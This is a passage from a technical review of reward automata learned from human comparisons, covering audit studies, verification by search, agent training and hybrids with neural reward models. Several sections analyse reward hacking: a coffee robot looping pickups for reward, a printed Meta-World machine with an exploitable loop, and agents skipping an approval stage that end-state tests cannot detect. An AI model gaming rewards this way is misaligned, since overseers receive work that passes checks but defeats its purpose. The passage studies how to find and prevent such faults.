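| Had to draw runs | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Had to draw runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy weren't significant, so drawing runs took roughly twice as long for no clear benefit. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, and the 65% average in this study isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45%. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy at this level unacceptable for most practical uses.

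The runs that people drew suggest one reason the exercise didn't help. Of the runs drawn without feedback, 34% broke the specification. But even correct runs could mislead people. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They had drawn three winning runs and missed a losing run that the specification also allowed. One participant used a better strategy, imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught.

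### From formulas to diagrams

Both experiments used formulas, whereas a person checking a reward automaton would probably look at a diagram of circles and arrows. A formula and an automaton can have exactly the same meaning, and *NeuroSTAR* (2026) explains that software can compile temporal-logic formulas over finite traces into finite automata. However, their sizes can differ a lot. "Reach the goal within 30 steps" is a short formula, but an automaton needs about 30 states to count the steps.

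A diagram could make some mistakes easier to spot, because loops and dead ends are visible and a reader can trace a path. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) reports such a mistake in an automaton from earlier work, which allowed an order of visits that the task didn't. Learning several small automata that work together, instead of one large one, avoided the mistake. However, the people who found it knew the task well and knew what to look for.

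Someone reading a diagram still has to think about every possible run, and this seems to have been the main difficulty in the experiments, since translating the symbols into English didn't help. Diagrams with many propositions also have formulas on their arrows, so some of the difficulty with notation returns. Even people who already know temporal logic misread it in regular ways, and *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad et al., 2024) catalogues these errors.

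Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson tested how six features of state-machine specifications affect readability for computer scientists and aerospace engineers, including how the notation presents overall structure and transition conditions. *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines* presents a controlled experiment on how well end-users understand and write missions in the two forms. People wrote the specifications in both studies, and a learned automaton may be harder to read because its states have no names and nobody planned its structure.

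The design of a diagram also affects how well people understand it. *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (2024) compared a new way of drawing examples that satisfy a specification with that of an existing tool. Participants answered 63% of questions correctly with the new diagrams and 48% with the existing tool's. In a separate test with 30 people, adding pictures to the diagram raised accuracy from 73% to 87%. Each diagram showed a single example, which is easier to understand than an automaton that covers all of them.

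A learner can also search for an automaton that is easier to read. *Unsupervised Automata Learning via Discrete Optimization* (2023) adds terms to the search that favour automata with fewer connections between states, or with more transitions that stay in the same state. Its examples show four automata learned from the same data. None is clearly the most readable, so the paper leaves the choice to the user.

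The results on formulas show that experts can misread even a short formula with a precise meaning. They don't measure how accurately people read automaton diagrams. A claim that people can audit a learned automaton therefore needs its own test.

### What a program can prove

A program can cover every trace by searching the machine's states, whereas a person may get tired or stop at the first winning run.

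The simplest check is reachability. A program marks the starting state, then every state that one transition leads to from there, and so on until it finds no new ones. If this search never reaches the only transition that gives a reward, no agent can get any reward. If it reaches a state from which no further reward is possible, the designer can check that only real failures lead there.

To check a rule about the order of events, the program runs a second small machine alongside the automaton. For the rule "never rewarded unless approved first", this machine has two states, "not yet approved" and "approved", and moves from the first to the second when the label contains the proposition "approved". The program then searches pairs of states, one from each machine. If it can reach a pair that contains "not yet approved" and take a rewarded transition from there, the rule fails, and the path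 to that transition is a counterexample. If the search ends without finding one, the rule holds for every trace.

The program compares two versions of an automaton in a similar way, feeding the same labels to both and looking for a reachable pair of states from which a label earns different rewards. If it searches the shortest traces first, it returns the shortest trace on which the versions differ. Spot's *ltlcross*, a tool for testing software that translates formulas into automata, makes a related comparison. It intersects one automaton with the complement of another, so any trace in the intersection is accepted by the first and rejected by the second.

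These searches take little time compared with collecting human answers. For two automata with ten states each and 256 labels, the program examines at most $10 \times 10 \times 256 = 25{,}600$ cases. With twenty propositions the limit is about 105 million, which a computer can still handle.

### A loop that pays

Suppose a learner and a designer have produced this four-state machine for delivering coffee. At most one event happens per step, and any event not listed leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward.

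| From | Event | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | coffee picked up | has coffee | 1 |
| has coffee | cup put down | no coffee | 0 |
| has coffee | office | delivered | 10 |
| no coffee, has coffee | decoration broken | failed | 0 |

Each row looks reasonable. People prefer a run that reached the coffee to one that didn't, so the designer added a small reward for picking it up. An agent that has put its cup down has no coffee, so the machine returns to its starting state. If none of the comparisons included a second pickup, the learner has no evidence for separating "put the coffee down" from "never had it".

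A cycle search finds the problem in three steps:

1. It marks the states that are reachable from the start, which here means all four.
2. It groups states that can reach each other. "No coffee" and "has coffee" form one group, while "delivered" and "failed" are each on their own.
3. It looks for a transition that pays a reward and stays inside its group. The pickup transition does, so it must be part of a loop. The way back completes the loop: coffee picked up, cup put down.

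If some transitions carry penalties, the program has to add up the rewards around whole loops. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, can detect any loop with a positive total. In this machine, a penalty of 1 for putting the cup down would bring the loop's total to zero.

What an agent does with the loop depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Assume that picking the cup up and putting it down each take one step, and that the office is three steps from the coffee machine. Counted from the first pickup, the two plans are worth

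$$\text{deliver: } 1 + 10\gamma^3 \qquad\qquad \text{loop forever: } 1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

| Discount factor | Deliver | Loop forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 10.7 | 50.3 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is to deliver the coffee, so the fault stays hidden. Above about 0.946, the best plan is to stand at the coffee machine forever, picking up the cup and putting it down.

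A time limit can hide the fault in another way. If a run lasts 100 steps, rewards aren't discounted, and the first pickup comes at step 1, the agent earns the most by picking up coffee 49 times and delivering the last cup at step 100, for a total of 59 instead of 11. A test that checks only whether the coffee arrived would count this run as a success.

The example also shows that people can read each transition correctly without understanding the reward. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) noted that researchers had no comprehensive way to assess such understanding. It describes an earlier experiment that asked people to pick the best run for an agent with a given reward. By that test, someone who expects the coffee machine above to produce a quick delivery has misunderstood it, even if they can explain every row of the table.

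The shortest counterexample to the "approved first" rule is a single event, "coffee picked up", because the machine gives a small reward for the pickup. If the designer meant only that deliveries need approval, the rule was wrong. Once the rule is corrected, the program returns the counterexample "coffee picked up, office", because the machine ignores approval altogether.

### Whether the reward is the right one

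Someone who knows the purpose of the task has to decide whether a loop should give a reward, because none of these checks can determine that. In a patrol task, the agent should earn a reward for every round, but the cycle search would report that loop too.

The proofs also stop at the labels. If the approval detector responds to the message "not approved yet", the agent gets paid for unapproved deliveries, however sound the proof. Nor can the designer state a rule about meetings if the automaton has no proposition for the meeting room. (The same limit applies to an automaton extracted from a neural network, with the further problem that a proof about the automaton may not hold for the network.)

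In the capture-the-flag experiments, a program could have answered every question, because winning had an exact definition. The researchers needed one in order to mark the answers. For most real tasks nobody has written down exactly what people want, so a program can't take over the judgement. It can, however, choose what people look at. Hurley and colleagues suggest procedures that automatically show people edge cases, where a run satisfies the specification but may violate its purpose. For a reward automaton, a program could list the shortest trace to each paying transition and one round of each paying loop:

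| Trace | Total reward | Question for the person |
|---|---|---|
| coffee picked up | 1 | Should coffee that never arrives earn anything? |
| coffee picked up, office | 11 | Is this a complete delivery? |
| coffee picked up, cup put down, coffee picked up | 2 | Should the second pickup earn more? |

People seem to judge single traces better than whole specifications. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which students and researchers decided whether a single trace satisfied a formula. The students and researchers were right more often than the capture-the-flag participants, but they already knew the logic and had only two answers to choose from. They also had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. In a study at Bosch, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) found that automotive engineers understood a counterexample more easily with an explanation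 than as raw output from a model checker, a program that tests whether a system satisfies a formula.

*CEDAR* (2026) shows a person correcting learned automata through examples. Its automata describe rules for an agent in the game Minecraft, and a human expert supplies traces that the current automaton gets wrong:

| Rule | Counterexamples from the expert | States in the final automaton |
|---|---|---|
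| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 |
| Mine only at night | 5 | 5 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 |

These small numbers suggest that an expert can correct automata of this size without months of work. But the expert was one of the paper's authors. As *CEDAR* acknowledges, its experiments don't measure how much people would disagree, and a mistaken counterexample can teach the system the wrong rule.

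A trace contains only the detectors' outputs, so it can't reveal a bad detector or a missing proposition on its own. A designer could show the person a recording of the run next to its trace. If the person sees the robot roll through a meeting, or sees the label "approved" appear when nobody has approved anything, they have found a fault that searching the automaton could not reveal. This check works only for runs that someone has recorded or can simulate, so unlike a proof, it doesn't cover every trace.

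### Reward trees as a readable alternative

The decision tree that Bewley and colleagues use in place of a neural reward model asks a series of questions about the current step, such as "is the altitude below 50?". Each path ends in a leaf, which gives the reward for that step. Their method builds the tree in four stages:

1. *Score whole runs.* It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to find totals that explain the comparisons.
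2. *Divide the totals among steps.* Each step gets an equal share of its run's total, and a leaf's reward is the average share of all the steps that land in it. If a leaf contains two steps worth 0.5 and one worth 0.2, its reward is 0.4.
3. *Grow the tree.* It adds whichever question most reduces the number of comparisons that the tree predicts wrongly.
4. *Prune the tree.* It removes questions to minimise the number of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each leaf.

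The tests used three simulated flying tasks: joining another aircraft in formation, chasing it as it turned, and landing. For each task, a program that knew the true reward compared runs, giving 1,000 answers about 200 runs. The researchers then measured how much an agent lost by using the learned reward. On their scale, 0 means that it did as well as an agent with the true reward, and 1 means that it did no better than random actions. These are the medians of ten repetitions:

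| Task | Neural reward model | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Formation | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Landing | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The neural models did better on every task, but the trees' losses were small on two of the three. A negative value means the learned reward led to better behaviour than the true one, possibly because it gave the agent more guidance along the way. The true reward for formation flying was a simple weighted sum, which a tree can only approximate in steps. The gap was smaller on the tasks with more complicated rewards, though three tasks are too few to establish a trend.

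Both kinds of model also tolerated wrong answers, with no significant drop in performance until about 20% were wrong. They still performed reasonably well with only a quarter of the comparisons. An exact automaton learner such as REMAP has no comparable tolerance for wrong answers. The trees had an easier problem, though, because they ignored the order of events and the designers gave them useful measurements such as distance and altitude.

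For the chase task, Bewley and colleagues examined a 17-leaf tree that had correctly learned to give a low reward below an altitude of 50. The agent trained on it flew too low in only 8 of 500 runs. But the tree had missed the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, since its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. It also used some measurements that were irrelevant to the true reward. The researchers could recognise these faults because they could compare the tree with the true reward. Without that comparison, a pilot reading the tree would have to know already that 43.3 was too far away.

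The researchers could also use the tree to trace a reward back to the answers it was based on. The leaf for flying too low contained 30 steps from four runs. In all 49 comparisons between a run that had entered this leaf and one that had visited the neighbouring leaf without flying too low, the program had preferred the higher-flying run. An automaton could similarly let a designer see the comparisons that led REMAP to separate two states. If "has coffee" were a separate state because of a single doubtful answer, the designer could check that answer before training an agent.

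Bewley and colleagues didn't test whether other people could read their trees, and the decision-tree format gave no significant advantage in the capture-the-flag study. *ReShap* (2026) tested whether 50 participants could work out from a decision tree which action it would choose in particular situations from the game MsPacman. That task involves following a tree through one decision at a time. Auditing a reward is harder because the auditor has to predict what an agent will do over a whole run to collect that reward.

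## Training an agent on the learned automaton

As in the coffee task, an agent that sees the pair $(s, u)$ of world state and machine state can learn with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. But there are more pairs than world states. With five machine states, an algorithm that treats every pair as unrelated has to learn the way down the same corridor five times. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this approach as their baseline and show how an algorithm with access to the machine can avoid the repetition.

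### Replaying one step for every machine state

Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s, u, a)$ of the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in the pair $(s, u)$. After a step that leads to $(s', u')$ and earns $r$, it moves the estimate towards what the step suggests:

$$Q(s,u,a) \leftarrow Q(s,u,a) + \alpha\Bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',u',a') - Q(s,u,a)\Bigr]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. If $u'$ is a final state, the term with the maximum is zero because the agent can earn no more reward.

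The environment's transitions don't depend on the machine's state. The algorithm can therefore take an observed transition and its label, look up the reward and next machine state that would have followed from every other machine state, and make the same kind of update for each. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these extra updates counterfactual experiences. With five non-final machine states, one step in the environment gives five updates.

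The coffee task has two such states, $u_0$ (no coffee) and $u_1$ (has coffee). Suppose all estimates start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent without coffee walks down from square (4, 5) into the office. In a later run, still without coffee, it walks down from (4, 6) to (4, 5).

| Observed move | Updated for | Next machine state | Reward | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) to the office | $u_0$ | $u_0$ | 0 | 0 |
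| (4, 5) to the office | $u_1$ | accepting | 1 | $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ |
| (4, 6) to (4, 5) | $u_0$ | $u_0$ | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 6) to (4, 5) | $u_1$ | $u_1$ | 0 | $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$ |

The agent has never held a cup, but it already has estimates that lead it from (4, 6) to the office once it does.

Replay needs an algorithm that can learn from steps its current policy didn't choose. Q-learning and its neural versions can do this, but PPO can't use such steps directly. The world state $s$ must also include everything that affects the next world state. If a full cup slows the robot down and $s$ doesn't record whether the cup is full, replay will train the robot on the wrong delivery speed.

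Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that table-based Q-learning with replay still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every pair. The policy is optimal for the automaton the designer supplied. If a learned automaton has a transition in the wrong place, replay copies that mistake into the agent's estimates as efficiently as it copies the correct transitions.

### Rewarding progress through the machine

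Replay doesn't help an agent that has no reason to look for the coffee in the first place. Reward shaping gives it one by adding $\gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$ to the reward for each step, the same formula that Müller and Kudenko used with a vision-language model. Here the potential $\Phi$ comes from the machine. Camacho and colleagues compute it by treating the machine as a tiny world in which the agent can make any label occur at will. From $u_1$, an office label pays 1 immediately, so $u_1$ is worth 1. From $u_0$, the coffee label has to come first, so $u_0$ is worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. They set each potential to minus this value, and to 0 for final states, which gives the following extra rewards:

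| Event | Original reward | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| nothing happens, no coffee yet | 0 | 0.09 |
| coffee picked up | 0 | 0 |
| nothing happens, has coffee | 0 | 0.1 |
| office reached with coffee | 1 | 1 |
| decoration broken, no coffee yet | 0 | 0.9 |
| decoration broken, has coffee | 0 | 1 |

Delivering is still the better plan even when the agent is rewarded for breaking a decoration. Breaking one ends the run, so the agent loses the small rewards it would have collected by carrying on. Over a whole run, the added rewards come to the same discounted total of 0.9 for every plan. The four-move delivery from the first section rises from 0.729 to 1.629, while breaking a decoration on the first move rises from 0 to 0.9, so delivering keeps its advantage of 0.729.

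This equality holds for complete runs, but an agent early in training has seen only a few of them and may pursue the decorations for a while. The formula requires good and bad endings to have the same potential, so the designer can't simply lower the reward for bad ones.

In Camacho and colleagues' experiments, reward shaping helped on the office floor and in a grid modelled on Minecraft, but made no difference in WaterWorld, the only one of the three domains that needed a neural network. When Toro Icarte and colleagues later trained agents on all ten WaterWorld tasks together, shaping made every method worse. Neither group has a firm explanation for its WaterWorld results.

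A learned automaton supplies both the reward and the potential, so shaping only speeds the agent toward whatever the automaton rewards.

### Fewer steps in the environment

Researchers use "sample efficiency" to describe reducing either the number of steps an agent takes in its environment or the number of answers people have to give. An automaton might do either, and there is good evidence that automata reduce the number of steps.

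In the early experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, agents with replay learned four tasks on the office floor much faster than the baseline over 60 runs. The gap was wider in the Minecraft-like grid, where rewards are rarer and plain Q-learning did very poorly.

Another test used continuous control with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The robot had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps, and the machine gave a reward of 1,000 for each lap. With replay, the robot completed nine laps on average by the end of training. The baseline algorithm did no better than random movement, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing.

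Replay worked well here because a robot heading for one end of the track often passes the other, which gives a reward in a different machine state. In a second task, the robot had to run past a series of checkpoints, and only the last one gave a reward. A robot that never gets near the last checkpoint gets no reward in any machine state, so replay helped only in some runs. A hierarchical method did better by training a separate policy for each transition, with a bonus for reaching that policy's own checkpoint. But each policy was trained without regard to what came after its checkpoint, so on the back-and-forth task the robot ran past the turning point at full speed and completed about six laps.

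The extra updates take computing time. Training on all ten WaterWorld tasks took 23.4 hours with replay and 3.1 without. The added time is worthwhile for a physical robot, whose steps are slow and wear it out, but may not be for a fast simulator.

More recent work saves further steps. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, present QR-Max, which builds one model of how the world moves, shares it among all machine states and plans with it. To know every part of the problem, it needs about

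$$|S||A|\,m_E + |S||U|\,m_U \qquad\text{observations instead of}\qquad |S||U||A|\,m$$

where each $m$ is the number of observations that makes one entry reliable. For 108 squares, four actions and five machine states, assume that ten observations settle a movement. One is enough for a machine transition, because these involve no chance. The total is then 4,860 instead of 21,600. On five maps with seven reward machines each, Trapasso and colleagues report that QR-Max needed 10 to 100 times fewer steps than several other methods, including Q-learning with replay.

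QR-Max requires a limited set of actions, so it can't control a robot's joints directly. But its model of the world doesn't depend on the rewards, so the model remains valid when the designer corrects the automaton. Prob-IRM, by contrast, restarts the agent's training whenever it learns a new automaton.

Other researchers have extended replay to richer machines:

- *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to the machine, for tasks such as collecting a taxi passenger and dropping them off within a time limit. Replaying steps with different clock readings raised returns significantly and shortened the runs.
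- In Varricchione and colleagues' task of matching visits to A with visits to C, an agent with a counting automaton learned the task with replay but not with plain Q-learning.
- *Do It for HER* (2026) combines replay with hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed run as a successful attempt to reach wherever it ended. For continuous control, a machine with $|U|$ states then gives $2|U|$ artificial runs for each real one.

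### Fewer answers from people

These reductions in training steps don't show that an automaton needs fewer human answers than a neural reward model, because replay and shaping start only once the reward is known. An agent could learn in a tenth of the steps even if its reward took ten times as many comparisons to infer.

Studies of preference learning measure the second saving directly. *CRED*, for example, evaluates methods by how accurate the learned reward is after a given number of comparisons, in a lunar landing game, tabletop manipulation and navigation. Its rewards aren't automata, but the same measure would work for automata.

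A fair test would give both learners the same answers about the same runs, and would also give the network the propositions and some form of memory. Otherwise, the automaton would receive "coffee" and "office" as inputs while the network had to detect both in raw images, and the automaton's score would include the benefit of the designer's work. Bewley and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for reward trees, and networks did slightly better with the same 1,000 answers.

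Learning an automaton could take more or fewer comparisons than training a network. A small automaton has few parts to determine, so in principle well-chosen questions could settle it quickly. But exact learners such as REMAP use thousands of comparisons to fill a table, including comparisons of traces that no agent would ever produce, while a network can learn something from whatever answers it gets. For someone who wants to learn from people, saving comparisons matters more than saving simulated steps, because a person's time usually costs far more than simulation.

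### Larger environments and machines that nobody taught

The most varied tests of training on automata use machines written by a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. In the system presented by Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, the process goes as follows:

1. A generator model reads a description of the task and an image of the environment, and writes the machine's states, transitions and rewards.
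2. A critic model looks for missing cases, unnecessary states and rewards that an agent could exploit. The generator revises its draft over several rounds, and a person can take over the critic's role.
3. The models write and review a short Python function to detect each event.
4. The generator adds an instruction to each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A language model turns the instruction into a vector, which the agent sees in place of the state's number.
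5. The agent trains on the sum of the environment's own reward and the machine's.

When the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the machine gives rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 1 for the three stages and subtracts 0.2 if the agent drops the key. The researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for all the main machines and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

| Environment | Task | Result with the machine | Human correction |
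|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid DoorKey | key, door, goal | beat every baseline at every grid size | none |
| three harder MiniGrid tasks | several keys, doors and rooms | near-perfect reward, while the baselines made no progress | on some tasks |
| Craftium, a 3D world like Minecraft | wood, stone, iron, diamond | consistently completed the sequence, while the baseline barely started | none |
| Meta-World, a simulated robot arm | five tasks, such as placing a puck on a shelf | higher success than with a single final reward on most tasks | reward values rescaled on every task |
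| XLand-MiniGrid | up to ten tasks at once | stayed high as tasks were added, while the baseline declined | none |

The MiniGrid baselines included an agent that gets a bonus for curiosity and a language model that chooses the actions itself. Another baseline used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to score how well the current image matched the goal, but it made no progress on any task.

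These environments go well beyond OfficeWorld, but some of the baselines are weak. Creus Castanver and colleagues replaced Meta-World's handwritten reward, which guides the robot throughout the task, with a single reward for success. Their results therefore show that the learned automaton works better than almost no guidance, but not that it works better than a carefully designed reward. Their training procedure stores only the steps the agent took, so the gains came from the intermediate rewards and the instructions rather than from replaying steps it didn't take.

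The instructions let an agent reuse what it has learned. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third, made up of similar subtasks, without further training. A machine inferred from comparisons has unnamed states, so someone would have to describe them before an agent could reuse its learning in this way.

#### Errors in the drafts

The drafts had several kinds of errors. In one unlocking task, the model omitted the transition for an agent dropping the key, and a person told it to add one. In another, the reward machine gave rewards too rarely, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. On Meta-World, agents learned to grasp the object but didn't move it, so a person changed the size of the rewards.

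The Meta-World machine printed in the paper still has a loop with a positive total reward. The robot gets 0.20 for approaching the object and 0.40 for grasping it. Dropping it incurs a penalty of 0.40 and returns the machine to its starting state. The robot is still close to the object, so it gets another 0.20 for approaching it. Fifteen rounds add up to 3.00, whereas a clean run from start to success gets 2.90 from the machine. Creus Castanver and colleagues prove that their rewards preserve the best policy only if no loop has a positive total, and they state that all their machines meet this condition. The cycle search from the previous section would have found this loop immediately. The loop would disappear if dropping the object returned the machine to the "near the object" state instead.

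The printed Craftium machine has a different fault. Its transitions go from wood to stone to iron, but its reward lines all start from the first state, so as written it gives a reward only for wood. This is probably a printing error, since agents learned the whole sequence. A program can catch this kind of mistake, which is easy to miss when reading.

#### Detectors that read images

ARM-FM's MiniGrid detectors read the simulator's memory to find out what the agent is carrying and whether a door is open, but a physical robot has no such memory. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces these detectors with a vision-language model that labels one image at a time, while the reward machine tracks the order of events. During live training, a smaller network imitates the model's labels, because querying the large model at every step would take too much compute.

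The system handles wrong labels by tracking a belief over machine states, as Prob-IRM does, and by adding some knowledge about the world. If a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, the machine includes that step, so a false "drawer open" label can't complete the task on its own. Parac, Ardon and colleagues report higher success rates than other methods that use vision-language models for rewards, in a grid world, robotic manipulation and 3D object collection. Their method still needs some correctly labelled runs to estimate how often each detector is wrong.

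In all these larger environments, researchers or foundation models wrote the automata. Corazza and colleagues infer theirs, but from the numerical rewards an agent receives during training. These results show that training an agent on an automaton can work in 3D worlds and continuous control, but they aren't evidence that those automata could be learned from preferences. The evidence for training agents on automata learned from comparisons is REMAP's low regret on gridworlds, with a program as teacher, and Smith and Wang's small experiment in Minigrid.

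### What a drafted machine leaves for comparisons

If a model can draft a reward automaton from a paragraph of text, people don't need to answer thousands of questions to build one from scratch. They can use comparisons to correct the draft and set its reward values.

A designer could ask the model for several drafts and use a program to find traces on which they differ. If each comparison ruled out half of the remaining drafts, three would be enough to choose among eight. However, this only works if one of the drafts is right, and drafts from the same model may all omit the dropped key.

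Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, show how a learner can use an automaton drafted by a GPT model without trusting it completely. The draft describes which traces could earn a reward, and the learner looks for a small reward machine that agrees with both the draft and the rewards it has observed. If a trace earns a reward that the draft had ruled out, the system sends the trace back to the model and asks for a better draft. After a fixed number of requests, it continues without a draft. The paper reports 30% faster convergence in two case studies. Its counterexamples came from observed rewards, but a person's preference for a trace that the draft treats as worthless could serve the same purpose.

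Setting the values is a much smaller problem than finding the structure. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest that a user could draw the machine's graph and let an algorithm learn the rewards from demonstrations. Comparisons would also work. If $n_i(A)$ is the number of times run $A$ takes transition $i$, and $w_i$ is the unknown reward for that transition, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-\sum_i w_i\,[\,n_i(A) - n_i(B)\,]\bigr)}$$

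The Meta-World machine has nine transitions that carry a reward or penalty, so there are nine weights to estimate. This resembles problems where learning from people's answers already works well, in which the designer supplies the features and the learner only weighs them. An occasional wrong answer would shift the weights slightly rather than break the automaton. The designer could also require the weights around each loop to sum to zero or less, so that repeating a loop never adds to the total reward.

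The learner needs runs that fail at different stages. Two successful runs that take the same transitions have the same counts, so comparing them gives no information about the weights. If no weights fit the answers well, the automaton's structure may be wrong.

Comparisons also wouldn't have fixed the problem on Meta-World, because the automaton already ranked moving the object above just holding it, as people did. The designer changed the reward values because the agent had stopped making progress. People's answers can determine how good a run is, but a designer still has to find rewards the agent can learn from.

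## Using an automaton next to a neural reward model

A designer can use an automaton for part of the reward and a neural network to score qualities such as smoothness or tone. How best to divide the reward between them depends on what neural reward models can do on their own.

### Networks that read the whole run

A recurrent network updates its memory, a vector of numbers $h_t$, at every step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad \hat r_t = g(h_t)$$

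Here $x_t$ is what the network observes at step $t$, and $f$ and $g$ are learned functions. When an agent enters the office, $h_t$ can still reflect an earlier visit to the coffee machine, so the network can score a delivery higher than an empty-handed arrival. A transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, processes all the steps together and learns how much weight to give each earlier step when it scores a later one.

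Researchers can train both an automaton and a neural reward model on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. With the neural model, nobody has to name the events or build detectors, scores can take intermediate values, and a few wrong answers do little harm. However, the network has to learn from examples that the coffee matters, and it may lose track of the coffee on a walk much longer than any in its training data. An automaton stays in its "has coffee" state for any number of steps. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses a hidden automaton to investigate when training on rewards teaches this kind of tracking.

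### How language-model agents earn rewards

A language-model agent works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines the agent's state as its prompt plus all its tool calls and their outputs so far. This state contains the whole history, so a reward for doing things in the right order is already Markovian, and the agent doesn't need an automaton as memory. The automaton is still useful for making the rule behind the reward explicit.

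*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that the reward is usually zero until the end of the run, when the agent gets a score from a correctness check or a learned reward model. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), tests inspect the final state of the environment "independently of the form of the trajectory". Tests like these can't distinguish an agent that deployed software with approval from one that deployed the same software without asking.

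A single score at the end also gives the agent little to learn from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard training method for agents. GRPO samples several runs of the same task and calculates how far each run's reward $r_i$ is from the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The agent becomes more likely to repeat runs with a positive $A_i$. If four runs all fail and get a reward of 0, every $A_i$ is 0 and the agent learns nothing. If an automaton gives a reward of 0.25 for each completed stage and the runs get 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, their $A_i$ values are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat the run that got furthest.

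Researchers have other ways to give more detailed feedback. Some program the feedback directly. *MATCH* (2026) describes earlier methods that give separate credit for the right tool, the right argument names and the right values, or that penalise unnecessary calls. Others score each step with a separate reward model or a language model acting as a judge. *PAIR* (2026) avoids both by calculating step scores from the agent's own internal representations. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* trains software-engineering agents with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

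These rewards do some things better than an automaton:

| Source of the reward | Advantage over an automaton | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network that reads the whole run | needs no named events | people can't read its memory |
| Test of the final state | needs no record of the steps | ignores how the agent got there |
| Language model with a rubric | can assess tone, clarity and design | can misjudge a run |
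| Score for each step | can reward progress within a stage | the agent may learn to exploit it |
| Programmed check of tool calls | can compare exact names and values | covers only what the programmer foresaw |

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens and apps, makes a similar division. It describes rules as precise, learned rewards as dense, and language-model judges as broad but prone to hallucination.

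*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a method close to a reward machine. It defines milestones as key changes of state and, in successful runs, gives positive rewards only to the steps that reach one. The milestones adapt as the agent's strategy changes, whereas a reward machine's transitions stay fixed until somebody revises them.

### The automaton tracks the stage and the network scores quality

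The most direct combination adds the two rewards:

$$r = R(u, \ell) + w\, r_{\text{net}}(s, a, u)$$

$R$ is the automaton's reward for label $\ell$ in machine state $u$, $r_{\text{net}}$ is the network's score, and $w$ is the weight given to that score. The network also receives $u$, so it can favour smooth movement while the robot carries a full cup and speed when it doesn't.

The danger is that the agent may skip a stage to get a better quality score. Suppose the network's scores range from −1 to 1, a run has 50 steps and $w = 1$. A run that completes the stage as badly as possible gets the stage bonus $B$ minus 50. A run that skips the stage but has perfect quality gets 50. The first run is worth more only if

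$$B - 50 > 50, \quad\text{so}\quad B > 100$$

For $T$ steps, the bonus $B$ has to exceed $2wT$, which is 1,000 for 500 steps with $w = 1$. Discounting raises this minimum if the bonus comes late. With the same $w$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus on the last of 50 steps, $B$ has to exceed about 129. The designer can reduce $w$ instead of raising $B$, since only their ratio matters. With $w = 0.01$ and no discounting, any bonus above 1 is enough for 50 steps.

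A large bonus can make quality harder to learn, because an algorithm that estimates returns has to distinguish totals above 100 that differ by only one point. This is less of a problem for GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. Once all the runs in a group complete the stage, they get the same bonus, so it cancels and quality determines which runs the agent learns from.

Ending the run is another way to protect a stage. *Agent World Model* (2026) stops a run at the first badly formatted tool call and gives a reward of −1. A language model, helped by code, judges the outcome only if the run ends normally. A designer could treat a skipped approval the same way, so that good work afterwards could not make up for it.

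The network can also serve as a potential. Müller and Kudenko keep theirs below 0.9 when the goal is worth 1, so that the agent still gets a positive reward for reaching the goal. A potential is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, even if the network changes during training. But because the added rewards cancel over a whole run, the network can't make a tidy delivery worth more than an untidy one. A potential therefore suits a network that helps the agent reach the next stage, but rewarding differences in quality requires the direct term.

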